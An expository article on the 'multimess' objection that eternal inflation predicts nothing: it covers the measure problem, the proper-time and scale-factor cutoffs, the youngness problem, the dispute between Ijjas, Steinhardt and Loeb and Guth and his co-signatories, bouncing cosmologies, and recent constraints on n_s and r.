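# The "multimess" objection: does eternal inflation predict everything and therefore nothing?

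## Eternal inflation and the problem of assigning probabilities

Cosmic inflation is a brief period of accelerating expansion that most cosmologists think took place in the very early universe. In *Cosmic Inflation Theory Faces Challenges* (2017), Ijjas, Steinhardt and Loeb argued that once inflation starts, it always continues somewhere, and that it leaves behind a "multimess" in which every outcome occurs and none is singled out as likely. Thirty-three physicists replied in a letter, published in Scientific American's *A Cosmic Controversy*, that inflation has faced many tests and passed them all. Members of both camps worked out the underlying physics, and they agree on much of it.

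### What inflation is for

Cosmologists wanted inflation to explain, among other things, why the universe is so uniform. The evidence for uniformity is the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light there is, which dates from some 380,000 years after the big bang, when the hot gas filling space had cooled enough to become transparent. Once astronomers correct for the Earth's motion, its intensity is the same in every direction to about one part in 100,000. Alan Guth, whose 1981 paper launched the theory and who later signed the letter of the 33, wrote in *Eternal inflation and its implications*, based on a 2006 talk, that without inflation, signals would have had to travel at 100 times the speed of light to even out the temperature in time. With inflation, a region small enough to even out by ordinary means does so before the expansion stretches it to a size larger than everything we can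 see.

The other classic puzzle is why space is so nearly flat. Space is flat, meaning that school geometry holds in it, only if the density of the universe has one critical value. In ordinary expansion, any departure from that value grows. For the density to be as close to critical as it is now, it must have matched the critical value to one part in 10^15 when the universe was a second old. During inflation, the departure instead shrinks in proportion to e^(−2Ht), where H is the expansion rate and Ht is the number of e-folds. An e-fold is expansion by a factor of e (about 2.72) in each direction. Sixty e-folds, the usual minimum, cut the departure by a factor of about 10^52, so the initial density hardly matters.

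Inflation is driven by a hypothetical field, the inflaton, which has a strength at every point in space. Its potential is the curve that relates the field's strength to its energy density, and cosmologists usually picture the field as a ball on a hill of that shape. The ball rolls slowly when it is high on a gentle slope, so the field's energy density barely changes even while space expands, whereas ordinary matter thins out.

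Guth derives the consequences of this in *Inflation and Eternal Inflation*. If a region grows while its energy density ρ stays the same, its total energy increases. Whatever is expanding it must therefore be pulling against a negative pressure, p = −ρ. In Einstein's equations, the acceleration of the expansion is proportional to −(ρ + 3p). For ordinary matter this is negative, so gravity slows the expansion. When p = −ρ, it becomes +2ρ, so gravity repels and the region grows exponentially, by a factor of e every 10^−38 seconds or so if the energy is as high as was assumed in many early models. The gravitational field supplies the new energy, because its own energy can become negative without limit. When the ball reaches the bottom of the hill, the inflaton's energy turns into hot particles, and ordinary cosmic history begins.

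The smoothing is not perfect, and perfect smoothing would conflict with observations. Quantum fluctuations make the inflaton's energy slightly higher in some places than in others. Where it is higher, inflation lasts a little longer, and the matter that forms afterwards is a little denser and hotter. These differences appear as warmer and cooler spots in the microwave background, and gravity later gathered the denser patches into galaxies. Baumann (2009), in *TASI Lectures on Inflation*, stresses that one mechanism explains both the large-scale uniformity and the small departures from it.

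### Why it tends not to end

The same fluctuations also make inflation hard to stop. In Guth's simplest picture, a region triples in size over some interval, while the field rolls down in one third of it and inflation ends there. That third becomes a pocket universe, with its own hot beginning and later history. (Guth prefers "pocket" to the more common "bubble" because these regions need not be round.) The other two thirds are still inflating, and each is now as large as the whole region was at the start. After the next interval there are four such regions, then eight. Inflation keeps ending in some places, but the amount of inflating space keeps growing, so inflation as a whole never ends. This is called eternal inflation. The multiverse is the collection of all pocket universes, and if inflation is eternal, their number is infinite.

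The real process is random and happens in three dimensions, but the picture's logic is correct. Inflating space decays much like a radioactive substance, with some chance of decay in each interval of time. But it also expands, and in any model that inflates for long enough to be useful, the expansion outpaces the decay.

This argument works well when the ball starts on a flat hilltop and lingers there. On a hill that slopes all the way, inflation need not end everywhere at about the same time either, but it takes a calculation to see why. In one Hubble time, the time in which space expands by a factor of e in each direction, a region's volume grows by e³, or about 20, producing about 20 regions of the original size. In each of them the field rolls downhill by a definite amount and also makes a random quantum jump, up or down. The jumps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of H/2π.

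Suppose the typical jump is as large as the roll. Then the chance that an upward jump more than cancels the roll is 15.9 percent, and on average 3.2 of the 20 regions end up higher on the hill than where the original began. One region has become about three, all at least as far from the end of inflation as the original was, and the same thing happens in the next Hubble time. Only one of the 20 regions is needed to replace the original, so inflation never ends if the chance of a net upward move exceeds about 1 in 20. If the jumps follow a bell curve, this requires their standard deviation to be more than 0.61 times the roll.

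That condition fails on the lower part of the potential, which is the part we have evidence about. Guth notes that the condition amounts to density variations of order one, and the variations in the microwave background are about 100,000 times smaller. The eternal regime lies well above this part of the potential, but not so high that one can attribute eternal inflation to unknown physics. For a potential that rises as the fourth power of the field, the threshold is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the Planck density, where physicists expect to need a quantum theory of gravity.

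Paul Steinhardt, who later co-wrote the 2017 article, discovered eternal inflation in hilltop models in 1983. Alexander Vilenkin showed the same year that such models are generically eternal, and Andrei Linde extended the result to sloping potentials in 1986. Vilenkin and Linde signed the letter of the 33. Guth called the case for hilltop models "really unassailable" and the case for sloping potentials less rigorous but essentially correct.

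Steinhardt has since returned to the question in *Anti-Ultralocality and Plateau Models of Inflation* (Shterenberg, Garfinkle and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored. The paper studies plateau potentials, which are nearly flat over a long stretch and which current data favour, by simulating a universe that starts out uneven. Its test for self-reproduction is close to Guth's, but with a slightly lower threshold that must hold for at least a Hubble time. In one run the field began by rolling downhill everywhere, which should favour a clean end to inflation, yet the whole simulated volume crossed the threshold well before 60 e-folds were complete. Other runs failed because they inflated too little. The code is classical, so it identifies where quantum jumps would dominate but does not simulate them, and the result for a realistic plateau height is an extrapolation. Still, critics and defenders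 broadly agree on the basic claim that inflation tends to be eternal.

### Doubts about the jumps

Piccirilli, León and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Eternal Inflation*, question whether the field really "jumps" at random, as eternal inflation requires. In quantum theory, a spread such as H/2π measures how indefinite a quantity is. It does not by itself mean that the field took one value here and another there. They argue that reading the spread as real random events requires something like a measurement, and the early universe had no observers to make one.

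But then there are no galaxies either, since the standard account of density variations depends on reading the spread in the same way. Piccirilli and colleagues therefore add spontaneous collapse, a change to quantum mechanics in which indefinite states settle at random without any measurement. This restores the galaxies but also makes eternal inflation possible again. To prevent it, they let the collapse rate fall off at very long wavelengths, and they find values of two new parameters that keep the jumps smaller than the roll and also fit the data from the Planck satellite. Their proposal consistently avoids eternal inflation, but it requires revising quantum mechanics with a collapse rate chosen partly for this purpose, and few cosmologists will accept that just to avoid a multiverse.

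String theory offers another possible way to avoid eternal inflation. According to the *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Swampland* (2025), eternal inflation is impossible if the de Sitter conjecture, a proposed rule that forbids potentials from being too flat, is true. The conjecture is unproven, and the guide warns that the apparent ban could be a lamppost effect, a product of where theorists have looked. The guide also lists sloping power-law potentials among those that can inflate eternally but need not. Eternal inflation is best treated as something most versions of the standard theory imply, but which could still be wrong.

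### Infinity divided by infinity

If inflation is eternal, then in Guth's phrase "anything that can happen will happen", and it will happen infinitely many times. The only exceptions are outcomes that break an absolute conservation law. The range of outcomes may also be very wide, because string theory appears to allow an enormous number of stable or nearly stable states of empty space, perhaps 10^1000, and the apparent laws of physics could differ from one to the next.

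The three critics quoted only those six words from Guth in Scientific American. In both of the papers where the phrase appears, it opens a section on the difficulty of calculating probabilities. Guth immediately explains that since nearly everything is possible, asking what is possible becomes trivial. To get predictions out of the theory, physicists must learn "to distinguish the probable from the improbable". Guth used the phrase to introduce that task, and then admitted that nobody knew how to carry it out.

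The fraction of pocket universes that have some property can't serve as its probability, because infinitely many have the property and infinitely many lack it, and infinity divided by infinity has no defined value. Guth illustrates the problem by asking what fraction of the whole numbers are odd. Nearly everyone will answer one half, and counting supports this: as you go through 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the fraction of odd numbers so far settles at one half. But if you list the numbers as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, the fraction settles at two thirds, even though every whole number still appears exactly once. With nine odd numbers before each even one, it settles at nine tenths.

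A measure is a rule that assigns probabilities to outcomes that each occur infinitely often. One way to define a measure is to choose an order in which to count the occurrences and a point at which to stop. The measure problem is the lack of an agreed principle for choosing among measures.

One can argue that whole numbers have a natural order, but pocket universes have none. Relativity prevents even the times at which they form from giving a unique order. Each pocket universe expands to fill all the space that light from its birth could ever reach, so no other pocket can form there. Any two births are therefore too far apart for a signal to pass between them, which means that observers can disagree about which came first and there is no fact to settle it. A physicist can pick a clock, extend it across all of space and count everything before a fixed time, but there are many ways to do this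 and they give different answers.

The differences do not fade as the count runs on, as Guth's tripling region shows. The number of new pocket universes doubles at every step, so the latest step always holds about half of all those formed so far. Suppose that half of the new universes at each step are of kind A and half are of kind B. If the clock is changed so that it registers every B universe one step later, the count always misses the newest B universes, which are half of all the B universes formed. Kind A then makes up two thirds of the total, however long the count runs. In a population that grows exponentially, most members are always close to the cutoff, so the result depends on where the cutoff is placed.

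Physicists have proposed many measures since Guth wrote, but the problem is still open. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, calls it unsolved, and *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) lists it among inflation's standing difficulties, most acute in models that inflate eternally. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025), which studies models whose potential has a nearly flat step partway down, gives a milder assessment. It says the problem "has not been fully solved" but that most approaches lead to similar conclusions. Its case is easier than most because all the pocket universes end up in the same kind of empty space.

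Defenders of inflation also need a measure for their own arguments. A standard worry is that inflation may be very unlikely to start, and Guth answers that this hardly matters in an eternally inflating universe. If one type of inflation is 10^1,000,000 times likelier to begin than another, but the other expands 0.001% faster, then within a second the faster type fills so much more space that the first type's initial advantage is undetectable. But this comparison counts volume at a given time on some clock, and Guth concedes that the argument does not specify which clock. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* concludes that anyone who refuses to weigh regions by volume when the answer is unwelcome must also give up eternal inflation as a statistical explanation of how inflation began.

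## The objection: a theory that allows every outcome predicts none

Both sides accept that nobody has solved the measure problem. Most defenders of inflation regard it as work still to be done, but Steinhardt came to think that it leaves the theory with no predictions at all. He argued this in 2011 in Scientific American's *Paul Steinhardt Disowns Inflation, the Theory He Helped Create*, which he wrote as a trial, with the case for inflation first and the case against it second. He begins the case against by conceding that the data agree very well with the predictions theorists made in the early 1980s. But theorists had derived those predictions from a picture in which inflation ends everywhere and leaves one smooth universe. When they learned that inflation is eternal, they kept the predictions, although nobody had shown that the new picture leads to them.

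Ijjas and Loeb joined the argument in response to the Planck satellite's first maps. With Steinhardt, they argued in *Inflationary paradigm in trouble after Planck2013* (2013) that the data favour plateau potentials and that plateaus make the multiverse problem worse. Guth, Kaiser and Nomura (2013) replied in *Inflationary Paradigm after Planck 2013*, and Ijjas, Steinhardt and Loeb (2014) answered them in *Inflationary schism after Planck2013*. Specialists had exchanged most of the arguments before the three critics coined the word "multimess" in their 2017 article.

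In the 2017 article, the critics also complain that inflation needs delicate starting conditions and that theorists can adjust its potential to fit almost any data. The multiverse objection doesn't depend on either complaint. In their reply, which Scientific American printed beneath the letter of the 33, the critics said that even after a physicist fixes every parameter of an inflationary model, the model still gives an infinite diversity of outcomes with none preferred.

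### The argument in four steps

1. Inflation is eternal, so it produces pocket universes without end.
2. Every outcome that the laws of physics permit therefore occurs, and occurs infinitely often.
3. Without a measure, none of these outcomes is more likely than any other, and inflation does not come with a measure.
4. A theory explains what we see by excluding alternatives. A theory that excludes nothing explains nothing, and no observation can count against it.

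Guth, Kaiser and Nomura accept that inflation is probably eternal. They think this is very likely if the inflation we have evidence of took place on a plateau, and seemingly unavoidable if the potential has several local minima, as string theory suggests. A few theorists have tried to avoid eternal inflation. Viatcheslav Mukhanov proposed ending the plateau in a steep wall, to keep the field away from values at which quantum jumps outweigh its roll down the potential. Ijjas and Steinhardt (2015), in *Implications of Planck2015 for inflationary, ekpyrotic and anamorphic bouncing cosmologies*, object that the result then depends very sensitively on how the field starts out, and that the wall often shifts the model's predictions outside the range the data allow. Steinhardt had argued more generally in 2011 that if inflation ends everywhere only when the universe starts in a special state, it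 no longer does what it was proposed to do, which was to explain our universe regardless of what came before.

The critics are not careful enough with the claim that every outcome occurs. Their 2014 paper quotes Guth and colleagues as saying "anything can happen and will happen an infinite number of times", but the January 2014 revision of the paper by Guth and colleagues reads "anything that can happen will happen an infinite number of times". The added "that" limits the claim to what physics permits. This correction weakens the objection only a little, because physics seems to permit a great deal. Quantum jumps differ from place to place, so some pockets come out flat and smooth and others curved or lumpy. Ijjas and colleagues also mention a bleaker possibility, that eternal inflation dissolves into random quantum fluctuations everywhere and never produces a region like ours. They meant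 "multimess" to cover both cases.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Guth and colleagues answer that "anything that can happen will happen, but not with equal probability." The measure problem is that physicists don't know how to define these probabilities. They could still be unequal, though the critics' phrase "none preferred" suggests that they are equal.

The philosopher John Norton examines this step independently in *Eternal inflation* (2018) by imagining an infinite array of fair coins, all tossed, one of which is ours. Our coin has a one-half chance of showing heads because of how coins behave, regardless of how many other coins there are. The difficulty arises only when we try to calculate that chance by counting heads across the whole array, which again means dividing infinity by infinity. Eternal inflation also has both kinds of probability. Quantum theory gives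 definite chances for what the field will do next in a particular region, and some measures use those chances by following a single path through the multiverse. Norton notes that the weakness of these measures is that the answer depends on where the path begins.

Norton nevertheless ends up close to the critics. Norton thinks both camps wrongly assume that we must reason about pocket universes with probabilities or not at all, when we could use a weaker logic, the kind that suits a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. This logic permits some inferences, but it gives equal chances to virtually every way of dividing the pockets into those like ours and those unlike ours, so it can't help anyone decide for or against eternal inflation. The third step is therefore close to correct if no measure can be justified, though defenders expect that one can be.

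The last step has little force without the third. The critics call it a misconception that one failed experiment kills a theory. They say people usually patch a failing theory until it excludes so little that they lose interest in it, and by that standard they give the multimess "zero power". But a theory can be informative without excluding anything. The hypothesis that a coin is fair permits every sequence of heads and tails, yet a thousand heads in a row would be overwhelming evidence against it. A statistical theory only needs to make some outcomes improbable, and for eternal inflation that requires a measure.

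### Weighting by volume, and the youngness problem

Ijjas and colleagues have a good case for calling volume the natural measure for inflation, because the theory's defenders have weighted outcomes by volume from the beginning, including when they argue that it hardly matters how rarely inflation starts.

Physicists can count outcomes in an eternally inflating universe with the proper-time cutoff, which stops the count at a set time on ordinary clocks carried along by the expansion from a finite patch of space. This method runs into trouble because space inflates so quickly. In the fastest-inflating regions, distances may grow by a factor of e in a time τ of about 10^−37 seconds, so the inflating volume grows as e^(3t/τ). New pocket universes form in proportion to the volume available, so pockets that formed a time Δt before the cutoff are rarer than brand-new ones by a factor of e^(3Δt/τ).

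Our universe is about 14 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10^17 seconds. If τ is 10^−37 seconds, the exponent 3Δt/τ is about 10^55, and Guth and colleagues calculate a suppression of roughly 10^(−10^55). Ijjas and colleagues call this "one of the worst failures in the history of science".

The same arithmetic applies among pockets that have observers, so excluding newborn pockets because they contain nobody does not solve the problem. *Cycles in the Multiverse* (Johnson and Lehners, 2011) considers everything that had to happen before someone could read the paper, including the birth of the pocket universe, the formation of galaxies and the Earth, and evolution. All of this could presumably have taken one second less. Under the proper-time cutoff, pockets where it did are vastly more common than pockets where it didn't. The paper puts the factor at 10^30, which is far too low. It assumes that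 the inflating volume doubles every 10^−30 seconds, which gives 10^30 doublings in a second and a factor of 2^(10^30). Observers should therefore expect to live in the youngest universe that could hold them, and we evidently do not. Physicists call this the youngness problem.

Guth and colleagues agree that observation "emphatically" rules out the proper-time cutoff, but they deny that it rules out inflation. The absurd prediction came from combining inflation with that cutoff, which is a particular rule for counting. Its failure therefore shows that at least one of the two is wrong, and they blame the cutoff.

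Their example of a better rule is the scale-factor cutoff, which differs from the proper-time cutoff only in measuring time in e-folds instead of seconds. Measured this way, volume grows as e^(3t) everywhere, whether an e-fold takes 10^−37 seconds or ten billion years, so the fastest-inflating regions have no advantage. At today's expansion rate, one second is about 2 × 10^−18 e-folds. Pockets where life evolved just as it did here, but one second sooner, are therefore more common than ours by less than one part in 10^17, which is too small a difference to cause a youngness problem.

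Guth and colleagues stress that the scale-factor cutoff is "just as much volume-weighted" as the other. It counts every volume below the cutoff equally. Weighting by volume therefore also requires a choice of clock, and relativity has no universal time that would make ordinary time the correct one. The critics can reply that ordinary time is the obvious choice. It is certainly more intuitive, but intuition is a weak reason to keep a rule that gives such results.

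### "Classic" and "postmodern" inflation

In their 2014 paper, the critics argue that defenders who change the measure have changed the theory. They say any prediction from inflation depends on the starting conditions, the potential and the measure. "Classic" inflation, their name for the textbook theory, keeps all three simple, with typical starting conditions, a potential with few adjustable numbers, and weighting by volume. In what they call "postmodern" inflation, the potential can be as complicated as string theory suggests, nobody knows the starting conditions, and the measure is still to be found. They borrowed the label from art and philosophy, where it refers to approaches that reject universal truths, because the apparent laws of physics in a multiverse may hold only locally. The word is loaded, and the defenders had not used it for themselves.

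The critics think both versions fail. Classic inflation makes a definite prediction that is wrong by a factor of 10^(10^55). Postmodern inflation avoids this only because its advocates pick the measure afterwards, to agree with what astronomers have already seen. Ijjas and Steinhardt add that weighting by volume is mathematically and logically consistent, and that defenders dropped it only because they disliked the answer. Steinhardt's 2011 article describes a search by trial and error for a measure that makes our universe probable. It warns that if the search succeeds, theorists will need a principle to justify that measure over its rivals, then another to justify that principle, and so on.

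Guth and colleagues reply that they did not use the Planck data to choose a measure, and the dates support them. Freivogel (2011), reviewing the field two years before Planck's first cosmological results, reported that recent work had ruled out several measures because they conflicted with observation. Researchers had narrowed their attention to a few proposals and found that some of the measures were equivalent. Freivogel expected many more tests of the remaining measures.

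The critics are right that theorists have used observations, such as the age of the universe, to reject measures. But rejecting a rule because it makes a 14-billion-year-old universe all but impossible is very different from tuning a rule to match the details of the microwave background. Scientists routinely discard assumptions that lead to absurd results. The regress is no more worrying here than elsewhere in physics, where physicists eventually accept a principle because it works or because it follows from a deeper theory. A deeper theory that singled out one measure would be much better, but none exists yet. Guth and colleagues say that they do not know the correct measure "or even what physical principles might determine the correct answer".

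It is harder to say whether any failure of this kind would lead the defenders to give up inflation. Guth and colleagues wrote that they would treat the success or failure of certain predictions, about how the last stage of inflation began at energies far beyond any experiment, as part of exploring the measure problem and not as a test of inflation. The critics took this as an admission that the measure will change whenever observations disagree, but Guth and colleagues do count the flatness of space and the pattern in the microwave background as tests. In the same paper, they also write that inflation would be in trouble if someone identified a class of universes and showed that it is far more probable than ours. This concession is real but weak while the measure is unsettled, because anyone who disliked the result could still dispute the measure behind it.

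The critics also argued from the multiverse that our observations fit inflation too well. If any outcome is possible, they said, we should have seen many large departures from the theory's simple predictions. Guth and colleagues compare this to a 1920s physicist worrying that quantum mechanics will make cars tunnel out of their garages. A new theory has to agree with the old ones wherever those have passed their tests, so an acceptable measure must leave ordinary probabilities roughly unchanged. An event with a one in ten chance should still happen about one time in ten. This requirement is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why nature should have a measure that meets it.

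### Predicting nothing and predicting the wrong thing

The 2013 paper also describes an "unlikeliness problem". It arises when a potential has a low plateau in the middle and high walls on either side, with a valley between the plateau and each wall. The field can reach the valley by rolling off the plateau or down the wall. The wall offers a much wider range of starting points and many more e-folds of inflation. If we weight by volume, the field should have rolled down the wall in nearly all the space where it ends up in the valley, yet the Planck data favour the plateau. The critics conclude that the data favour a kind of inflation that the theory makes exponentially unlikely.

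Guth and colleagues found it a "peculiar position" for critics to claim both that eternal inflation makes inflationary theory unable to predict anything and that the theory clearly predicts something other than what Planck saw.

The distinction between classic and postmodern inflation offers critics a possible way out of the contradiction. They can say that inflation predicts the wrong thing if we weight by volume, and predicts nothing if we do not. These claims are consistent with each other, and if both are true, inflation is in trouble either way.

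The argument still fails if there is a third option, and the scale-factor cutoff appears to be one. It weights by volume, assigns definite probabilities, and does not favour a longer period of inflation. Suppose one kind of pocket inflates for ten e-folds more than another. Its volume ends up larger by a factor of e^30. But to finish inflating by the same cutoff, it must have started ten e-folds earlier, when there was less inflating space for it to start in by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. According to Guth and colleagues, every measure that physicists currently consider acceptable shares this feature, so the extra e-folds on the wall no longer count in its favour.

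The wall's wider range of starting points might still favour it. Guth and colleagues say this argument would be persuasive if there were a single field that began at random at the highest energies. They think the last stage of inflation more likely began when the field tunnelled out of an earlier, temporarily stable state, in which case the wall's width is irrelevant. But they admit that nobody can yet calculate whether the plateau or the wall should dominate, so their reply removes a wrong prediction but doesn't replace it with a correct one. They also say that multiverse calculations have so far dealt with little beyond gross features such as the cosmological constant (the energy density of empty space) and the curvature of space. The critics can fairly call that meagre after three decades, but it is some progress.

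The 2017 article, written for a general audience, omits the "if". It says that most universes will not be flat or smooth, and soon after that no kind of universe is more probable than another. "Most" has no meaning in an infinite collection without a measure, so the charge of inconsistency does apply here.

### Would a bounce avoid the multimess?

The critics' preferred alternative is that the big bang was a bounce. In bouncing cosmologies, an earlier universe contracts slowly for billions of years, which smooths and flattens it as inflation was meant to do, and then rebounds into the expansion we see. Such theories "do not produce a multimess", Ijjas and colleagues wrote in 2017, because no rapid expansion happens during the smoothing. A region that is late to finish contracting keeps shrinking while its neighbours bounce and expand, so it remains a negligible part of the whole instead of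 coming to dominate it. Steinhardt was more cautious in 2011, when he wrote that the cyclic theory, in which bounces recur about every trillion years, "may have its own problems".

Guth and colleagues answered that the cyclic theory has a measure problem too, and cited Johnson and Lehners. Lehners works on cyclic models and has published with Ijjas and Steinhardt, so the point does not come from opponents of the theory. In the cyclic theory, each cycle includes a long period, like the present one, in which dark energy accelerates the expansion. Johnson and Lehners point out that accelerating expansion is the main ingredient of eternal inflation. If the potential has a hilltop or a dip just beyond the part that drives this stage, the field can get stuck there, either by starting there or through a rare quantum jump. Space around it then inflates forever and produces pocket universes, some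 of which go through endless cycles of their own.

They found that weighting by volume can work in such a multiverse. After each bounce, the inside of a cyclic pocket is hot and dense and expands very fast. If the energy density outside is below about (10 GeV)^4, the pocket outgrows its surroundings and the youngness problem disappears. That limit is about 10^60 times lower than the energy density usually assumed for inflation. The youngness problem could return when they added ordinary inflationary pockets, which need a much higher energy density outside. These results assume that the universe can pass through a bounce predictably, which they acknowledge is unproven.

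Both sides cite Johnson and Lehners's paper accurately. The critics cite it to show that weighting by volume is a workable measure in some cosmologies, and they argue that its failure in inflation is therefore evidence against inflation. Guth and colleagues cite it because Johnson and Lehners also say that their model still has a measure problem, with many possible cutoffs and no way to decide in advance which is correct.

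Guth and colleagues go further and believe every cyclic model has the problem, since it arises wherever everything possible happens infinitely many times. Johnson and Lehners showed less than that, because they studied only models in which eternal inflation starts somewhere. A cyclic theory with no hilltop or dip in the wrong place might avoid eternal inflation. Even then, they note, some versions of the theory produce density variations that differ from place to place within each cycle, so anyone asking which values are typical has to decide how to count. The claim that a bounce leaves no multimess is safest for a finite universe that bounces only once.

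## The reply: inflation is tested in our own region

Guth, David Kaiser, Linde and Yasunori Nomura wrote a letter that Scientific American published in May 2017. The 29 other signatories included Stephen Hawking, Steven Weinberg, Edward Witten and senior members of the teams behind COBE, WMAP and Planck, the three satellites that mapped the microwave background. The letter answers one claim in the critics' article, that inflation "cannot be evaluated using the scientific method", and never mentions the measure problem. It points out that over 9,000 scientists have written more than 14,000 papers on inflation, which shows only that the theory is popular. The critics replied that they had argued against appeals to authority. The letter's better argument is a list of predictions that could have failed.

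### The predictions and the Standard Model

The predictions come from what the letter calls standard models, in which a single inflaton rolls slowly down its potential. These models make nearly the same predictions for most of what astronomers can observe, and theorists worked them out before the measurements were available. One prediction is that space should be flat. When Guth proposed inflation, the average density of the universe was uncertain by at least a factor of three. Astronomers have since measured it to about half a percent, and it matches the critical value for flat space.

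The other predictions concern the faint variations in the microwave background. These variations should be nearly scale-invariant (almost equally strong at all angular sizes), adiabatic (ordinary matter, dark matter and radiation all vary together) and Gaussian (their strengths follow a bell curve). Observations since 1992 have confirmed all three properties, along with a predicted pattern in the light's polarization called E-modes. A second pattern, B-modes, would reveal gravitational waves from inflation. Nobody has seen it yet, but standard models predict different strengths for it, so the failure to detect it rules out only some of them.

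Critics complain that theorists can adjust the potential at will. The letter replies that the Standard Model of particle physics has at least 19 parameters that physicists had to measure, and nobody calls it untestable. Physicists also tried many versions of that theory before they found one that fitted the experiments.

This is a good answer to the complaint about flexibility, but the critics reply that inflationary models differ from the Standard Model even when every parameter is fixed. Once physicists have measured its parameters, the Standard Model gives a definite probability for each result of an experiment. The critics say that an inflationary model still yields every outcome and prefers none, which makes it "immune from any observational test".

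The letter also compares inflation with the older big bang theory, which left several questions open but still correctly predicted the amounts of the light elements. That comparison is weaker, because the starting conditions were an assumption of the big bang theory, whereas the multiverse is a consequence of inflation.

### What the newest data do to the simplest models

Cosmologists now distinguish inflationary models mainly by two numbers. The spectral index, n_s, describes how the strength of the early density variations changes with their size. A value of 1 means no change, and in simple models it is usually slightly lower. The tensor-to-scalar ratio, r, measures the strength of primordial gravitational waves relative to that of the density variations.

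Balkenhol, Camphuis and colleagues (2025), in *Inflation at the End of 2025*, combined data from Planck, the South Pole Telescope (SPT), the Atacama Cosmology Telescope (ACT) and the BICEP/Keck experiments, which search for B-modes. They found n_s = 0.9682 ± 0.0032, which is about ten standard deviations below 1, and r below 0.034 at 95 percent confidence.

The limit on r has ruled out some popular textbook models. In 2013, when the limit was 0.12, Guth and colleagues could still write that the data "hardly rule out simple models with polynomial potentials". One of those models, whose potential rises as the square of the field, predicts an r of about 0.14, four times the present limit. Balkenhol and colleagues find that even the closest power-law potential that curves upwards is 4.8 standard deviations from the data. Potentials that flatten out fit better. Two well-known examples are Starobinsky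 inflation, which adds a term to Einstein's theory of gravity, and Higgs inflation, in which the Higgs field serves as the inflaton. They are 2.0 and 1.3 standard deviations from the data, respectively, so both are still viable.

They look worse once cosmologists add the galaxy survey of the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). Two works from 2026, *Initial conditions for inflation* (2026) and *SPT-3G D1* (2026), report the same upward shift in n_s as Balkenhol and colleagues:

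| Source | n_s, microwave background only | n_s, with DESI |
|---|---|---|
| Balkenhol and colleagues | 0.9682 ± 0.0032 | 0.9728 ± 0.0029 |
| *Initial conditions for inflation* | 0.9693 ± 0.0029 | 0.9737 ± 0.0025 |
| *SPT-3G D1* | 0.9701 ± 0.0034 | 0.9742 ± 0.0030 |

With DESI included, Balkenhol and colleagues put Starobinsky inflation 3.9 standard deviations from the data and Higgs inflation 2.9. Both figures assume a particular number of e-folds and use an approximation that may matter at this precision. DESI does not measure n_s directly, but it favours a lower matter density than the microwave background does, and in a joint fit a lower density pushes n_s up. The two kinds of data disagree by 2.8 standard deviations in this analysis, and *A Global Overview of Starobinsky Inflation beyond slow-roll with CMB-BAO data* (2026) cites a figure of 3.7 for the combination of ACT and SPT. Discarding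 Starobinsky inflation would be rash until someone explains the mismatch. *Inflation in a nutshell* (2026) treats the need for a higher n_s as an open question.

Individual models can clearly fail, but it is less clear that inflation as a whole can. Balkenhol and colleagues also describe a family of potentials that matches the lower n_s if the visible part of inflation lasted 47 e-folds and the higher one if it lasted 55. Chowdhury, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Inflation after Planck*, admit that a small non-adiabatic signal would rule out only the simplest models, since models with several fields could explain it. They compare inflation to gauge theories, the family that includes the Standard Model, which would be hard to refute in general although each specific theory makes precise predictions. The comparison is fair, but it means that much of the evidence supports particular models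 more directly than it supports inflation itself.

### Does a local prediction need a global measure?

Each of these tests assumes that our region inflated on a certain potential, and quantum theory then gives the probability of each pattern in the sky. Guth and colleagues argue that earlier history hardly matters, because the field settles into the same slow roll from a wide range of starting points and the last 60 or so e-folds stretch any older traces far beyond what we can see. This is why the letter says that a multiverse "in no way interferes" with testing. Inflationary models describe how inflation happened in our part of the universe, and physicists can test them here. Predicting from first principles which model holds here is a separate and "loftier" goal.

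*Inflationary Perturbation* (2017), a post on a cosmology blog, states the general principle that a theory can predict something we can never observe and still be testable, if it has another necessary consequence that we can observe. But the critics deny that inflation's observable consequences are necessary, since some pockets with our potential will have a very different microwave background. The theory implies only that we probably don't live in one of those pockets, and that probability has no clear meaning without a measure.

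An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of measure can change a prediction. Suppose each pocket has a 0.1 percent chance of showing an odd pattern in its microwave background, because a quantum jump held the field up and added 3 e-folds of inflation. If we count every pocket once, the odd pattern has a probability of 0.1 percent, and observing it would be good evidence against the model. Now suppose we weight pockets by their final volume. Three extra e-folds multiply the volume by e^9, or about 8,100, so for every 99.9 units of volume with the ordinary pattern, about 810 have the odd one. The odd pattern now fills 89 percent of the total volume, and the model predicts it even though the potential and all its parameters are the same.

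Local predictions therefore survive only if the measure does not favour delay. The scale-factor cutoff meets this condition, because the odd pockets' earlier start cancels their extra volume and the probability returns to 0.1 percent. A measure that disfavoured delay would cause the opposite problem by favouring patterns that come from a shortened inflation. So "in no way interferes" is too strong, because the multiverse leaves local tests unaffected only under some measures. The defenders have to argue that the right measure is one of those.

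### A model whose prediction changes

*Eternal inflation near inflection points*, by Eemeli Tomberg and Konstantinos Dimopoulos, studies a kind of model that some theorists already use, in which the potential has a nearly flat step so that inflation will produce small black holes. Normally the field crosses the step and rolls on, and the resulting universe matches the microwave background. In rare places, a large jump leaves the field on the step. The fraction of space where the field is still there after N e-folds falls as e^(−λN), where λ depends on the step's shape, while the volume of space grows as e^(3N). If λ is 3 or less, inflation on the step never ends. All three models in the paper meet this condition.

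The stranded regions then keep producing new pockets. The field is more likely to leave the step downhill, which produces a pocket so uneven that it probably collapses before life can appear. If a jump instead throws the field back uphill, the field rolls down again and leaves a pocket that is smooth out to some distance and very uneven beyond it. Smoothness over a larger distance requires a larger, rarer jump. If we weight by volume, typical observers therefore live in a pocket barely smooth enough to have produced them. They should see great unevenness on large scales, but we see none.

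Tomberg and Dimopoulos did not calculate the probabilities in detail, and they call their conclusion "probably controversial". They stress that the ordinary universe still exists in these models, with the usual predictions. But any large patch of it contains infinitely many of the uneven pockets, hidden inside black holes. The uneven pockets therefore exceed the ordinary regions in number as well as volume, and they think the result would hold even under a measure that avoids the youngness problem. If they are right, a measure that is neutral about extra e-folds can still change what a model predicts for the sky. The argument applies only to potentials that allow eternal inflation somewhere below the part we observe, which the plain plateau models do not.

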